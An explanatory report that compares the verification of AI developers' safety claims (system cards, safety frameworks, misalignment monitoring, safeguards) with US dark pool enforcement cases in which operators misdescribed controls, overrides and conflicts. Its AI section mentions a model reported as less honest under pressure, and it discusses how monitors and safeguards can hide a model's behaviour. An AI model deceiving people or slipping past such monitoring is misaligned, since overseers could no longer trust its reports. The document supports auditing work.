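# Verifying AI developers' claims about how their systems behave, with evidence from trading venues

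## What is being claimed, and why can outsiders not simply check?

An AI developer is a company that trains and offers AI models. It makes many statements to its customers and the public about how those models behave and how it keeps them under control. Here, each such statement is a public claim, and any difference between a claim and what the system or the company did is a gap. Outsiders can find some gaps by using the model, but others can be found only in the developer's private code, logs and internal records.

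Stock trading in the United States had a version of this problem earlier. Brokers ran private electronic trading venues, and their customers knew the venues' rules mostly from the brokers' own descriptions. Regulators later showed that several of these descriptions were false.

### How a dark pool works

An alternative trading system (ATS) matches buyers and sellers of shares, as a stock exchange does, but a broker owns and runs it, and it does not have to register as an exchange. A dark pool is an ATS that does not show its orders to the public before they trade. The broker is called the operator, and a customer with a contract to trade on the ATS is called a subscriber.

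Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares in one company. If it posts the whole order on an exchange, other traders see it and lower their bids, so the fund gets less for its remaining shares. A dark pool hides the order. Polcyn (2025), in *Patterns of Dark Pool Regulation*, traces the idea to the first electronic trading platforms of the 1980s and says it appeals to traders because the venue conceals the parties and the details of their orders until the trade is over, so a big order moves the price less.

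These venues grew from a niche into a sizeable part of the market. *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports about ten active dark pools in 2002 and 32 in 2009. It also reports that by early 2018 there were 33 ATSs, nearly all of them dark, with 11.4% of all share volume. Polcyn puts all off-exchange trading above half of the US market in 2025, but that total includes dealers who trade directly against their own customers.

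Such a dealer can decide order by order how to treat a customer. Topbas and Ye (2023) explain in *When A Market Is Not Legally Defined As A Market* that an ATS, by contrast, must execute orders by rules that it fixes in advance and that subscribers accept. The operator of a dark pool therefore had definite rules to describe, and its description could be right or wrong.

### Borrowed prices and stale ones

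A dark pool shows no orders, so it has no public prices of its own and has to use prices from elsewhere. It usually uses the national best bid and offer (NBBO), which is the highest price anyone is publicly bidding for a share on the US exchanges and the lowest at which anyone is offering to sell. If the best bid is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.02, a dark pool will often match a buyer and a seller at the midpoint, $20.01. Each side then gets a price one cent better than it would have got by trading immediately on an exchange.

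A venue needs quotes from many exchanges to calculate the NBBO. It can use a consolidated feed from a central processor, which collects the exchanges' quotes and finds the best prices, or it can buy a direct feed from each exchange and merge the quotes itself. Direct feeds cost more but arrive sooner, by a few thousandths of a second or less, a difference that a computer can use but no human trader would notice. The SEC noted that the venue's operator chooses the data source and the calculation method.

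High-frequency traders are firms that trade by computer at very high speed and often hold a position only briefly. Much of their business is ordinary dealing, in which they quote a buying price and a selling price and earn the difference. Some of it is latency arbitrage, which in a dark pool means trading at a price the venue has not yet updated.

In the pension fund example, part of the order is resting in a dark pool that relies on the slower feed. The fund has asked to sell at the midpoint, now $20.01. Good news about the company arrives, and quotes on the exchanges jump to $20.04 bid and $20.06 offered, so the true midpoint is $20.05. For a moment the pool's computer still holds the old quotes, while a high-frequency trader with direct feeds already has the new ones. The trader sends the pool an order for 10,000 shares, buys them from the fund at $20.01, sells them on an exchange at $20.04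 and keeps $300 before fees. The fund receives $200,100, which is $400 less than it would have received at the up-to-date midpoint.

*Sharks in the dark* (2023), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that at least 4% of dark trading happens at stale reference prices, and that high-frequency traders are on the profitable side of those trades 96 to 99% of the time. An earlier paper from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, however, found the net amount of such arbitrage fairly small, according to *Diving into the depths of dark pool pricing* by the law firm Allen & Overy. It also found that the fast firms generally gained at the expense of everyone else.

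Public exchanges also have speed contests. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill found about one race a minute in each large British stock. The races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses, so an investor who trades with a fast trader is likely to be dealing with one of a few specialists.

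A subscriber also had to understand a venue's order types. An order type is a standard set of instructions attached to an order, such as to trade only at the midpoint, to trade only in lots above a certain size, or to cancel at once if there is no match. Order types interact with the venue's priority rules, which determine whose order trades first when several are at the same price. A subscriber who knows of an order type that moves its orders up the queue has an advantage over one who does not.

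A fund could partly protect itself by choosing a pool that used fast feeds, let it avoid certain kinds of counterparty, or executed orders at random moments so that speed mattered less. (*Sharks in the dark* finds that this last measure works.) In each case the fund relied on the operator's account of its own system.

### What a subscriber could not see

A subscriber had the record of its own orders, with times, prices and sizes. In the example above, the fund would find that it sold at $20.01 and that the price then stood at $20.05, but bad luck could produce the same result. To tell whether stale quotes or bad luck was the cause, the fund would need to know which feed the pool used, how old the quotes were then, and who the buyer was. *Sharks in the dark* could measure stale trading because it uses regulatory data that identify the participant behind each order, and a subscriber has no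 comparable data.

The operator controlled every part of the venue. The SEC lists who could trade there, how orders were matched, the staff, the technology and, in many cases, the software that decided which orders reached the pool. Many operators were large brokers with other trading businesses, and some of those businesses traded in the broker's own pool. Subscribers could not see how much those businesses traded there, or whether information about their own orders was leaking to another desk at the same firm.

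Regulation ATS, which the SEC adopted in 1998, did require each venue to file a written description, called Form ATS, at least 20 days before it opened. The form covered the classes of subscriber and any differences in their access, how the system operated, and the procedures for entering and executing orders. An operator had to file an amendment 20 days before any material change and promptly correct anything it discovered had been inaccurate when filed. But the regulation deemed the form "confidential when filed", and the SEC received it only as notice and did not approve it. A registered exchange, by contrast, files its application and rule changes publicly, and the SEC reviews them.

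Some operators published details voluntarily. Otherwise, a subscriber had only what the operator chose to tell it, and could not compare that with what the operator had told the SEC. This lasted two decades, until a series of enforcement cases had exposed false descriptions and the SEC introduced a public form, Form ATS-N, for venues that trade listed stocks.

### Where AI developers make their claims

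An AI developer's customer similarly sees only what it typed and what came back, not the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the output), the filters around the model, the logs, or the meetings at which the company decided to release the model.

Developers make many of their public safety claims in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Safeguards are measures meant to stop the model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cyberattack skills and the model's welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and brought in outside testers for some.

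Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos for vetted users. A test result for one may therefore be wrong for the other, so each section of the card has to specify which one Anthropic tested.

System cards can report negative results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did, and that it was less honest under pressure. But a reader cannot tell whether the developer has reported all the negative results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about public information on AI systems generally, which rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or lets anyone judge whether the developer softened or withheld negative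 findings.

The second main document is the safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity can, given suitable tools and access, find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first model to reach that level. The framework calls for safeguards at that level even when only the company's own staff are using the model. By November, OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at the lower "High" level for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2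 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

A framework of this kind is a conditional promise, and the developer itself judges whether the condition is met. That judgement can be close. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company said it held this view "with some uncertainty". Its conclusion determines which safeguards its policy requires.

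### Four sorts of claim

AI developers' claims differ in what it would take to check them, and on that basis they fall into four sorts.

A capability claim is about what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Checking such a score requires the test questions, the scoring rules, the exact version of the model, and the settings, including how long the model could work and what software it worked with. If the test is public and the model is for sale, an outsider can try to repeat the test. The settings deserve the most suspicion, because an error in them changes the score but can't be detected from the score alone. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised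 the model's results on HealthBench, a test on health questions, to correct a misconfiguration in the original runs.

Behaviour claims concern what a model will or will not do when people use it. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that it had trained Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users whom it knows or predicts to be under 18, and that the model keeps to age-appropriate limits more consistently than its predecessor. Anyone can look for a counterexample to a claim of "never", and one is enough to refute it. Checking "more consistently" means comparing failure rates, which requires a large sample of realistic conversations with both models, an agreed definition of failure, and knowledge of whether the system had taken the user for a minor. OpenAI built its own test from some of its hardest real conversations, which outsiders do not have, and cautioned that the results do not show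 how often failures happen in ordinary use.

The behaviour a customer observes can also have more than one cause. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, examined pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched on. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that every version with the full production safeguards refused its requests about evading screening. With the separate biological filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. A customer who tried the same requests on the early version with its filters running would have seen only refusals, and might have attributed them to the model's training rather than to the filters.

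Safeguard claims are about the protections around a model. OpenAI states that it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what its users or the company intend, to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment of Astra. Whenever a customer's copy of the model can act through tools such as a browser or a code editor, a second system checks what it does. To confirm that the monitoring covers all such runs, someone would have to compare their number with the number the monitor processed, and look for routes that bypass it. To judge whether the monitoring works well, they would need a sample of alerts and the record of what staff did about them. A customer can't confirm either from a session that goes smoothly. Some safeguard claims are even harder to check. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, based on retrospective testing, it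 believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. To check that, someone would have to rebuild the old safeguards and run the incident through them.

Procedure claims are about what the company's own people do. OpenAI says that models like Astra must now pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before staff may use them widely. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. Outsiders can see whether a published report exists, but to check the rest they would need dated test results, access logs showing that nobody used the model early, and the rule on who may override a failed test. They cannot get this evidence by questioning the model, since a model that skipped its test may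 behave just as well as one that passed. OpenAI also wrote that it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards until that work complied. Outsiders would need the company's internal records to learn how much work was paused and who approved its return.

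## How did trading venues' descriptions differ from what their systems did?

Regulators' cases against US trading venues contain five kinds of gap between what operators said and what their systems did. Operators described a control that they did not run, overrode a control for some traders, told only some customers about a rule, did not disclose a conflict of interest, or kept using a description after it had stopped being true. Many of the cases contain several of these gaps.

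Operators also broke rules in ways that had little to do with their descriptions. In a February 2016 letter to the SEC, the Healthy Markets Association, a coalition of investors, listed eleven kinds of misconduct in cases against eight dark pool operators since 2011. One was accepting stock orders priced in fractions of a cent, which broke SEC rules whether or not the operator told its customers about it.

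Some of this evidence is also stronger than the rest. The SEC settled most of these cases by publishing an order with its findings, and firms usually accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. Barclays, ITG and Deutsche Bank, however, admitted wrongdoing. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains only allegations.

### Barclays LX and the promise to police trading

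Barclays had operated its dark pool, LX, since 2008, and by May 2014 it was the second-largest ATS for US-listed stocks. In December 2011 Barclays added a product called Liquidity Profiling, which sorted subscribers into six buckets by how aggressively they traded, from bucket 0 (most aggressive) to bucket 5 (least aggressive). Subscribers could block the buckets they wanted to avoid.

*FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (Singer, 2016) reprints the summary of the SEC's order against Barclays, which covers December 2011 to June 2014. Barclays admitted the facts in the order and that it had violated federal securities law. The SEC published three orders that day, and only Barclays made these admissions, according to SEC Actions' law blog post *SEC, NYAG Sanction Three Dark Pools*.

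"Aggressive" had a rough technical meaning. A chart in Barclays' marketing material used two measures of how aggressive a trader was, according to Sahni and Waggoner's (2015) *Consolidated Second Amended Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*, a shareholder lawsuit that draws heavily on the New York Attorney General's case against Barclays. One was the share of the trader's orders that traded against an order already waiting in the pool. The other, called one-second alpha, was how far the price moved in the second after the trade. Suppose a trader buys at $20.01 and the midpoint is $20.03 a second later. The trader has gained two cents a share, and the seller would have done better to wait. If this happens repeatedly, the trader probably has faster prices or a better forecast than the people it trades with. Brokers called such traders' orders "toxic".

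Barclays said that subscribers could use Liquidity Profiling to avoid certain traders, and that its own staff used it to watch the pool. Its marketing material said that graphic tools let the staff "continuously police" trading in LX. Barclays also claimed to run weekly surveillance reports to make sure there was no toxic trading.

The SEC found that staff did not continuously police LX with those tools and did not generally run the reports weekly, which leaves open that they ran them in some weeks. The New York Attorney General (2016), who settled a parallel case on the same day, made the stronger claim that Barclays neither policed LX continuously nor ran the reports weekly.

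The buckets also depended on staff reviewing the ratings regularly. According to the Attorney General's complaint, as Sahni and Waggoner quote it, Barclays admitted in an internal document of December 2013 that these reviews were "sporadic and sometimes not performed" for months at a time. A former senior employee told investigators that traders could stay in the wrong bucket for months. A fund that blocked buckets 0 and 1 was therefore blocking the firms rated as aggressive at the last review, which might have been months earlier.

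Even when the ratings were up to date, some subscribers had less protection than they probably supposed. The Attorney General alleged that Liquidity Profiling left out client orders that reached the pool through Barclays' own trading algorithms. It also protected a subscriber only while its order was waiting in the pool, not when it traded against someone else's waiting order. According to the complaint, Barclays disclosed neither limit.

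Barclays' third claim was that it could hold aggressive traders to account, for example by "refusing a client access". William White, its head of electronic equities trading, made this claim in a presentation at a public event in June 2012. The Attorney General alleged that Barclays had never shut out a trader for its behaviour. In January 2014 senior staff received an analysis that named more than a dozen high-frequency firms with a history of toxic orders, and Barclays kept all of them. Stempel's Reuters report on the amended complaint, *New York seeks to expand Barclays dark pool lawsuit*, adds the allegation that one firm, GTS Securities, traded millions of shares a day in LX despite a supposed ban in June 2012. The Attorney General did not list either allegation among Barclays' admissions in 2016, so they are weaker evidence than the findings about monitoring.

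### How an override let a blocked trader through

Barclays' staff could change a subscriber's bucket by hand, which the SEC called an override. Most overrides moved a subscriber into a more aggressive bucket, so that more funds would avoid it. But Barclays also moved some subscribers from the most aggressive buckets to the least aggressive ones without adequately telling other subscribers. It did this for its own market-making desk, which quotes buy and sell prices and trades with the bank's own money.

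An override of this kind worked as follows. The figures are invented.

1. A fund offers 10,000 shares in LX at the midpoint, now $20.01, and blocks buckets 0 and 1.
2. Liquidity Profiling measures a high-frequency trader's past trades and assigns it to bucket 0. When the trader sends an order to buy 10,000 shares, the matching software looks up its bucket, sees that the fund has blocked it, and passes over the fund's order.
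3. A member of Barclays' staff changes the trader's bucket from 0 to 5. The trader goes on trading exactly as before.
4. The trader sends the same order again. The software now finds a 5, which the fund has not blocked, and matches the two orders at $20.01.
5. A second later the midpoint is $20.03. The fund has received $200 less than it would have got by waiting that second, and it has traded with a firm of the type it had asked to avoid.

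The fund's block stayed on throughout, and the software applied it correctly, so anyone who tested only the blocking function would have found that it worked. The label that the software looked up was wrong. The fund's own trading record would have shown an ordinary sale at the midpoint.

The SEC found that Barclays made these changes to make the favoured subscribers' orders more likely to trade. A trader in bucket 5 could be matched with any order in the pool, including those of funds that had heeded the warnings and blocked the aggressive buckets. Barclays gained too, and Sahni and Waggoner quote estimates from internal documents that the growth from attracting more orders to LX was worth between $37 million and $50 million a year.

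The Attorney General alleged that Barclays had rated the market-making desk 4 when its trading belonged in bucket 0 or 1. Someone at the bank justified such overrides by saying "it is our darkpool, after all". The December 2013 document acknowledged that management had not set up a formal procedure for documenting overrides or referring them upwards, and that this could look like favouritism.

The two regulators give different impressions of how common the practice was. The New York Attorney General described the service as "riddled with exceptions" for favoured high-speed clients, whereas the SEC said that most overrides had the opposite effect. Both can be right, because a few overrides can matter a great deal if they cover firms that trade heavily. Barclays' admission establishes that harmful overrides happened, including for its own desk, but not how much money subscribers lost as a result.

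Barclays also did not report the override process in its Form ATS, although the rules required it to. The bank's public monthly statistics for LX now include an entry for overrides beside the figures for high-, medium- and low-alpha trading (Barclays, 2026, July edition).

### The chart without its largest aggressive trader

Barclays' sales presentation for LX included a chart with a bubble for each subscriber. A bubble's size showed how much the subscriber traded, and its position showed how aggressively. Most bubbles were well away from the aggressive corner, so LX looked safe to a customer glancing at the chart.

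The chart first appeared in December 2011, and Barclays left it unchanged for the next nine months, according to SEC Actions. In October 2012 Barclays updated it and removed the bubble for its largest subscriber with aggressive trading characteristics. It used the altered chart until May 2014. Throughout that period, Barclays stated in a footnote that the chart represented the "top 100 participants" in LX, with about 86% of trading, and that the analysis covered more than 11.3 million trades. In April 2014 Barclays changed the footnote to say that the data were from 2014, but it did not restore the bubble.

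The SEC's order calls the missing firm Subscriber 1. The Attorney General's complaint identified it as Tradebot Systems, a high-frequency trader, and quoted staff emails about removing it from the chart. One employee objected that this would falsify the data. A director replied that the chart was meant to market Barclays' ability to monitor its participants, not to show what was in the pool. A vice president who sold LX to clients disagreed and had always presented the chart as an accurate view of the pool, but was "happy to take liberties if we can all agree". The head of product development wrote that accuracy came second to the chart's purpose and that removing certain bubbles didn't really matter.

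A judge later gave the director's argument some support. In *People v Barclays Capital Inc*, Judge Kornreich (2015) remarked that a graph labelled "sample" did not represent the actual mix of traders, and that sophisticated investors would know the mix was always changing. In her view, the graph was not materially misleading. But she said this in passing, before the parties had argued the point under the amended complaint. The SEC based its finding on a version with the footnote, which made a specific claim about which firms the chart included. A reader could reasonably allow for a chart being a few months old, but not for someone removing the most important aggressive trader by hand. Barclays admitted a year later that it had done this to make the pool look safer.

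Barclays' marketing material also gave the aggressive share of trading, as 9% in early 2013 and 6% in March 2014. In the original complaint, the Attorney General alleged that the bank itself had classified as aggressive about 25% of the orders taking liquidity (those that trade against an order already waiting). The amended complaint raised the alleged figure to 25 to 30%.

The 6% and 25% figures may not measure the same thing. Every trade has a waiting side and a side that takes up the waiting order. If a quarter of the taking side was aggressive and none of the waiting side was, the share across both sides would be 12.5%, which is still about twice the brochure's 6%, rather than about four times. Judge Kornreich thought that words such as "aggressive" and "toxic" meant nothing to a sophisticated investor unless Barclays had told its clients exactly what it meant by them. The removed bubble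 is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a definition.

### Direct feeds, but not from every exchange

LX priced many trades from the NBBO, which Barclays calculated from the slower consolidated feed and from direct feeds from the BATS, ARCA and NASDAQ exchanges. Barclays never had a direct feed from the New York Stock Exchange for LX.

When one subscriber asked about this, Barclays answered that it used the consolidated feed for regional venues and direct feeds for "major exchanges". A subscriber would naturally have taken that to include the New York Stock Exchange. In April 2014, after Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* had made high-frequency trading a public controversy, Barclays told subscribers by email that it used direct feeds "to deter latency arbitrage", but did not mention the slower consolidated feed.

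Much of what Barclays said about its feeds was true, which made the false part harder to spot. LX got prices quickly for shares whose best quote was on NASDAQ. When the best quote was on the New York Stock Exchange, LX received price changes later than any trader with that exchange's direct feed, which left room for the arbitrage that Barclays had said in the email the feeds would deter.

### Controls that started late or stopped working

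Credit Suisse owned Crossfinder, the largest dark pool in the country, and Light Pool, an electronic communications network (an ATS that shows its best-priced orders publicly). It marketed both with a feature called Alpha Scoring, which was much like Liquidity Profiling. Alpha Scoring was supposed to use an objective and transparent method to measure subscribers' trading each month and identify those whose trading was "opportunistic".

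The SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016) reports that Credit Suisse's scoring of subscribers included significant subjective elements, was not transparent, and did not cover every subscriber each month. The New York Attorney General found that Credit Suisse updated the categories only occasionally, so subscribers were choosing their counterparties from stale data. Some high-frequency firms whose measured trading was opportunistic received a better rating on other grounds.

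Credit Suisse went further with Light Pool and promised to expel opportunistic traders. The venue opened in June 2011, but Credit Suisse did not apply Alpha Scoring there for the first year, so it had no scores on which to expel anyone. Even after scoring began, a subscriber that scored as opportunistic under one system identity could continue under another, and direct subscribers got the chance to resume trading. The Attorney General also found that Credit Suisse telephoned favoured participants to warn them when they were at risk of a bad score. Credit Suisse neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

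At Deutsche Bank, a software error caused the mismatch between description and behavior. The bank told clients that its order router, a program that decides which trading venue receives each part of a customer's order, ranked dark pools by the quality of the trades they delivered. The National Law Review (2016) reported that a data coding error had stopped the router from automatically evaluating the venues as advertised, and that clients did not learn of this. The bank settled with the SEC and the Attorney General in December 2016.

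The SEC found that Deutsche Bank had updated its router's venue rankings only once in about two years. At least two dark pools kept rankings that were too high, and the router sent them millions of orders that it would otherwise have sent elsewhere. The bank admitted wrongdoing. A client watching the router would still have seen it choose among venues and complete trades, because it was using a ranking, though an old one.

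A broken update and a skipped weekly report have the same effect on a customer, but they need different remedies. Barclays' staff knew whether they had run a report, but Deutsche Bank's description became false without anyone intending it, so somebody had to notice the fault before the bank could correct the code or the brochure.

### An exemption written into FTX's code

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was not subject to the rules for stock-trading venues, but its case shows the simplest form of override. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. FTX advertised an automatic system to stop one customer's losses from falling on the others.

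Suppose a customer deposits $1 million and borrows enough to hold $5 million of some coin. If the coin falls in value, the system liquidates the holding, meaning it sells the coins before the loss uses up the deposit. The lender gets its money back, and other customers' deposits are safe.

In its December 2022 complaint, the SEC alleged that FTX had secretly exempted Alameda from this system and given it a practically unlimited line of credit. Gary Wang, who had co-founded FTX and written much of its code, testified at Bankman-Fried's criminal trial in October 2023 that Alameda's account had a setting called "allow_negative", which let its balance fall below zero without triggering a liquidation. Its credit line eventually reached $65 billion. When Alameda withdrew more than it had, the money came from other customers' deposits.

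The prosecutors compared the code with a statement Bankman-Fried posted on Twitter on 31 July 2019, the day the setting was added, that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". Wang also testified that the size of the insurance fund shown on FTX's website was made up. Code generated the figure from the day's trading volume and a random number.

Bankman-Fried testified that he had wanted to protect Alameda from mistaken liquidations, after a fault in the system nearly caused one, but had not known how his colleagues coded the protection. An exchange can have an honest reason to protect a large market maker this way, since suddenly liquidating it might disrupt the whole exchange, but that does not explain why FTX told customers that no special treatment existed. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023. Wang had already pleaded guilty.

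Barclays' overrides changed a trader's label without changing the rule, while FTX's setting switched off the rule for one account. An ordinary FTX customer who tested the liquidation system with a small account would have seen both the warning and the sale work.

### Rules that only some customers knew

UBS's dark pool had an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, which let users set prices in fractions of a cent. SEC (2015) found that UBS pitched it almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders. If three funds are waiting to buy shares at $20.01 and a fourth buyer uses PrimaryPegPlus to bid $20.011, the fourth buyer goes to the front of the queue for an extra tenth of a cent a share, or ten cents on a hundred shares. The funds can't respond by bidding $20.012 because they don't know the order type exists.

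Between June 2010 and March 2011, UBS did not tell all its subscribers about an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, according to the SEC's order, though most eventually heard of it. The way it priced orders was also illegal, so full disclosure would not have made the order type acceptable.

A second hidden feature, which UBS called the natural-only crossing restriction, worked against the fast traders. It stopped selected orders from trading with market makers and high-frequency firms, but was available only for orders sent through UBS's own trading algorithms. UBS launched the restriction in March 2010 and did not tell all subscribers about it for roughly 30 months. A fund that sent its orders directly to the pool did not have this protection and did not know that others did. It may also have traded with fast traders more often, because those firms could not trade with the protected orders.

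UBS built both features on purpose and both worked as intended, but some of the pool's subscribers did not know about all of its rules. The pool's confidential filings with the SEC also described the fraction-of-a-cent orders and the restriction inconsistently and incompletely. UBS neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Credit Suisse ran a system called Crosslink that only two of its customers, both high-frequency trading firms, knew about. Crosslink alerted these firms to orders that other customers had submitted, and the New York Attorney General found that it let the firms trade with those orders directly.

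### Operators with an interest on the other side

Pipeline Trading Systems opened its dark pool in 2004 and described it as a place where big investors could find one another. It promised "natural" trading opportunities, meaning matches with investors who wanted the opposite trade, and said that the pool prevented news of an order from leaking. In October 2011 the SEC found that Milstream Strategy Group, a trading firm with the same owner as Pipeline, had filled most of the orders. *Rise in SEC Dark Pool Fines*, a survey in a Boston University law review, reports that Milstream filled more than 80% of them.

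WatersTechnology's *Liquidity Lost* describes how Milstream tried to predict what Pipeline's customers were about to do, then traded elsewhere in the same direction before filling their orders, rather than acting as a neutral stand-in for missing investors. For example, if Milstream guessed that a fund wanted 100,000 shares on offer at $20.00, it could buy them elsewhere and sell them to the fund after the price rose to $20.04. The fund would pay $4,000 more than it would have at the start, and that money would go to an affiliate of the firm it had trusted to keep its order quiet.

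Fortune's *SEC puts the light on dark pools* (2011) reported that Milstream's head of research also had access to certain trading information, which probably allowed Milstream to work out who the sellers were, or at least what trades were coming. The TRADE's *SEC fines Pipeline for “misleading” institutions over use of prop desk* reported that Fred Federspiel, Pipeline's chief executive at the time of the settlement, had managed Milstream from 2004 to 2006.

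Pipeline told subscribers and regulators that it had no trading desk of its own, but its affiliate, Milstream, made a profit from trading with subscribers in 2008, 2009 and 2010. Pipeline had some reason to use an affiliate, because a new pool with few orders is useless to customers, and a firm that stands ready to trade can keep it going until others arrive. But customers who didn't know about the affiliate couldn't decide for themselves whether a quick trade was worth the risk of dealing with it. Investment Executive reported that Pipeline and its two executives settled without admitting or denying the findings.

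ITG, which ran the dark pool POSIT, had built its reputation on being an "agency-only" broker, one that trades for its customers and never for itself. In August 2015 it admitted that it had run a secret trading desk, known inside the firm as Project Omega. The desk operated for more than a year from April 2010. For about eight months, it used live information on the trading of ITG's customers, including POSIT's subscribers, to run high-frequency strategies, at least one of which traded against those subscribers. The SEC found that Project Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares, including about 262 million with POSIT subscribers who did not know who they were trading with.

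The case against ITG is firmer than the one against Pipeline, because ITG admitted what it had done and its false claim was simpler. People can argue about what counts as the "natural" trading Pipeline described, but a broker's own accounts will show whether it trades for itself, which ITG said it never did.

Some operators passed subscribers' information to outsiders. eBX, which ran a pool called LeveL, told subscribers that their orders were confidential but let an outside technology firm keep information about unfilled orders and use it to decide where to send the firm's own customers' trades. In other pools, the operator's staff could see confidential information that they should not have seen. UBS gave 103 employees, most of them technology staff, full access to such information. This access doesn't prove that anyone used the information, but it means that keeping the promise of confidentiality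 depended on the good conduct of people subscribers had never heard of.

Virtu Americas, a broker, executed trades for large institutions and also traded on its own account in the same markets. The SEC sued Virtu in September 2023. It alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019 Virtu had failed to keep its own traders out of a database with customers' names and trades, and that it had misled customers about the barriers between the two businesses.

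The case ended on 2 December 2025. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) reports that Virtu agreed to a judgment about its policies for preventing misuse of customer information, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC agreed to permanently drop all its other claims, including those against the parent company. The claim that Virtu deceived its customers therefore remains an allegation, and the judgment does not establish that any Virtu trader misused the data.

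### Descriptions that went out of date

A description can become inaccurate when a venue changes and the description isn't updated. This was part of the problem with Barclays' bubble chart even before anyone removed a bubble, because the chart went nine months without an update while subscribers joined and left. Deutsche Bank's rankings became outdated in the same way. The clearest later example is Liquidnet, which operated three ATSs and settled with the SEC in 2025.

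Bloomberg Tradebook's case is similar, though its claim was about data rather than a dark pool. Tradebook, a broker, supplied customers with prices from the US options exchanges, and its marketing material said the data arrived "in fractions of seconds". SEC (2025) found that from September 2018 to at least June 2019, the data at times fell behind when trading was heavy. The delays averaged about 23 seconds and sometimes reached several minutes.

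That average covers only the times when the data were late. In quiet periods the claim could be true, and a customer who tried the service then might have confirmed it. The data lagged in busy markets, when prices were changing fastest and an old price could cost the most. Tradebook knew about the delays and kept distributing the same material without adequately warning its customers. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

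## How were the false descriptions found out?

Bloomberg Tradebook's customers could have caught its late prices by comparing them with another source. Most of the other gaps between description and practice were harder for customers to see. Former employees exposed some, and an expert trader and government examiners exposed others. Economists with access to regulatory data measured stale prices across a group of British pools. Most customers still waited years for a public account of what had happened to their orders.

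### Former employees

When the New York Attorney General sued Barclays in June 2014, the office credited "a number of high-level former Barclays insiders" with significant help. The *Consolidated Second Amended Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*, from shareholders who also sued the bank, quotes this acknowledgement. Such witnesses are especially useful for proving that something did not happen. If an investigator can't find a weekly surveillance report, someone may have misfiled it, but a former employee who should have received it every week can testify that it never came.

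The shareholders' lawyers investigated without a regulator's powers. They traced more than 150 former Barclays employees and interviewed over 50. They also searched public sources and found William White's 2012 presentation about refusing clients access, which the Attorney General's complaint did not mention. But they relied heavily on the Attorney General's evidence for what Barclays had done. Anyone can collect a company's public claims, as long as the company leaves them up. According to the Attorney General's amended complaint, Barclays took the altered bubble chart off its website immediately after the first complaint.

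The Attorney General also alleged that Barclays fired a senior director who had refused to withhold a report on how the bank routed orders. No court tested that allegation, because the case settled before trial.

An insider also came forward in the Pipeline case. Peter Earle was a trader at Milstream, the affiliate that secretly filled most of the orders in Pipeline's dark pool. He approached the SEC after Milstream dismissed him, according to a letter from George Canellos, head of the SEC's New York office, reprinted in Brown's *The SEC and Whitleblowers*. He handed over his notes in early 2010, according to *And the Whistle Blows…*, a blog post by the law firm Orrick. By then the pool had been open for more than five years.

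The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) reports that in the pool's first four months, Pipeline's affiliate was a party to trades covering 97.5% of the shares. Every trader at the affiliate knew of its connection to Pipeline, but Pipeline hid it from customers. Pipeline renamed the affiliate Aurora Technology Partners after its director of research advised that the name "should sound like a technology firm", then moved the business to Milstream. For most of the time the pool operated, the two firms worked on different floors of the same building.

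Pipeline's customers did have one clue, the cost of their trades. A fund commonly measures this by comparing the trade's price with the market price when it placed the order. Pipeline mainly compared the trade's price with the volume-weighted average market price in the ten minutes before and after the trade. Suppose a fund places a buy order when the market price is $20.00. The affiliate guesses that the fund is a buyer and buys the stock elsewhere, and the price rises to $20.04. Fifteen minutes later, with the price unchanged, the affiliate sells to the fund at $20.04. The trade cost four cents a share by the fund's measure but nothing by Pipeline's.

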